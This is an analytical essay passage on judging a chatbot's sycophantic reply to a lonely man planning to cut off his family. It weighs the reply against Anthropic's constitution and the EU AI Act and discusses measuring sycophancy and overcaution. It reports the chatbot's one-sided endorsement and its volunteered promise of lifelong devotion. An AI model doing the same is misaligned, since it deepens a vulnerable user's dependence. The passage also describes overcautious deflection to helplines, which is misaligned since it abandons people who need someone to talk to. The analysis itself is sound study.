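Vulnerability is the main factor that counts against the reply, and severity adds some weight. Consent and proximate cause count in its favor, so someone who cared mainly about autonomy could weigh the factors in the table and allow it. The separate rules count against the reply more clearly. Confirming the plan after hearing only one side is sycophantic, and "I will always be there for you" encourages him to rely on the chatbot just as he is giving up other people. He didn't ask for that promise, so the higher standard for volunteered statements also applies to it.

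The constitution wouldn't support a lecture either. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, even risky ones, while voicing concern. To reply well, Claude might take his complaints seriously, admit that it has heard only his side, and ask whether he'd want to stay in touch with anyone in the family.

The AI Act's ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques probably doesn't apply. Agreeing with someone isn't obviously such a technique, although a promise of lifelong devotion from software comes closer. The larger obstacle is that the user arrived with a plan, so it would be hard to show that he took a decision he wouldn't otherwise have taken. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities may not help him, because loneliness is not clearly among those it covers. A regulator would have a much better case if his earlier messages showed him wavering for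 weeks and the chatbot had claimed to know that his sister was lying to him.

### Separating the fact, the manner and the alternative

An assessor can avoid the useless zero by asking about three things separately.

The assessor first asks whether this person would have had the information in mind at that moment without the chatbot. The man would have, so the assessor can leave the information out of the assessment.

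The second question is whether the manner of the reply left him worse off than the same facts would have without the endorsement or the promise. The sycophancy experiments suggest that endorsement would make him surer of himself and less willing to make up with his sister. They can't show by how much, because they involved milder quarrels and didn't include a neutral chatbot. What is available on the web doesn't affect this comparison.

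The third is what he would have done without the chatbot. He might have called a cousin who would have argued with him, posted in a forum where strangers urge each other to leave their families, or sat alone and brooded. Comparing the chatbot with these alternatives may well favor the company. The result also varies between users, so it is more useful for judging whether the product does good overall than whether this reply was acceptable.

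A favorable answer to the question about the fact doesn't imply favorable answers to the other two. Most of the frameworks already include at least one of these questions in some form. The constitution comes closest to including all three, although its only example of counterfactual impact concerns the fact.

### Can anyone measure manner?

One objection is that a web search can usually settle whether information is freely available, while whether a reply was supportive or sycophantic is a matter of taste on which even experts disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether its chatbot's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, they agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

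That is a real limit, but manner can still be measured. Cheng and colleagues counted how often models endorsed what users had done, and Microsoft's detector checks for promises to take the user's side. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance, alongside the update that OpenAI credits with cutting undesirable replies. The company chose the tests and defined "undesirable", so the size of the improvement is open to question, but it can hardly claim that manner is unmeasurable. Assessing availability also takes judgment, because a web search shows only that a fact is public, not whether this person would have had it in mind.

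Overcaution is a bigger worry, since rules about manner could make a chatbot cold, just as fear of lawsuits could. Anthropic gives the example of training Claude to recommend professional help whenever emotional topics come up, even when that isn't in the person's interest. The model might generalize from this that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing another California bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. The bill would have kept children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm, and Newsom feared that it could ban minors from using such products altogether.

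Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 in every 100,000 conversations about family are harmful, and that a detector flags 90 percent of those and 2 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 harmful conversations and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 22 false alarms for each correct flag. If the chatbot ended every flagged conversation with a helpline number, those 22 people would lose someone to talk to, and a few of them may have nobody else. They would lose almost nothing if the chatbot instead stopped agreeing for a moment and asked what the user's sister would say about the argument.
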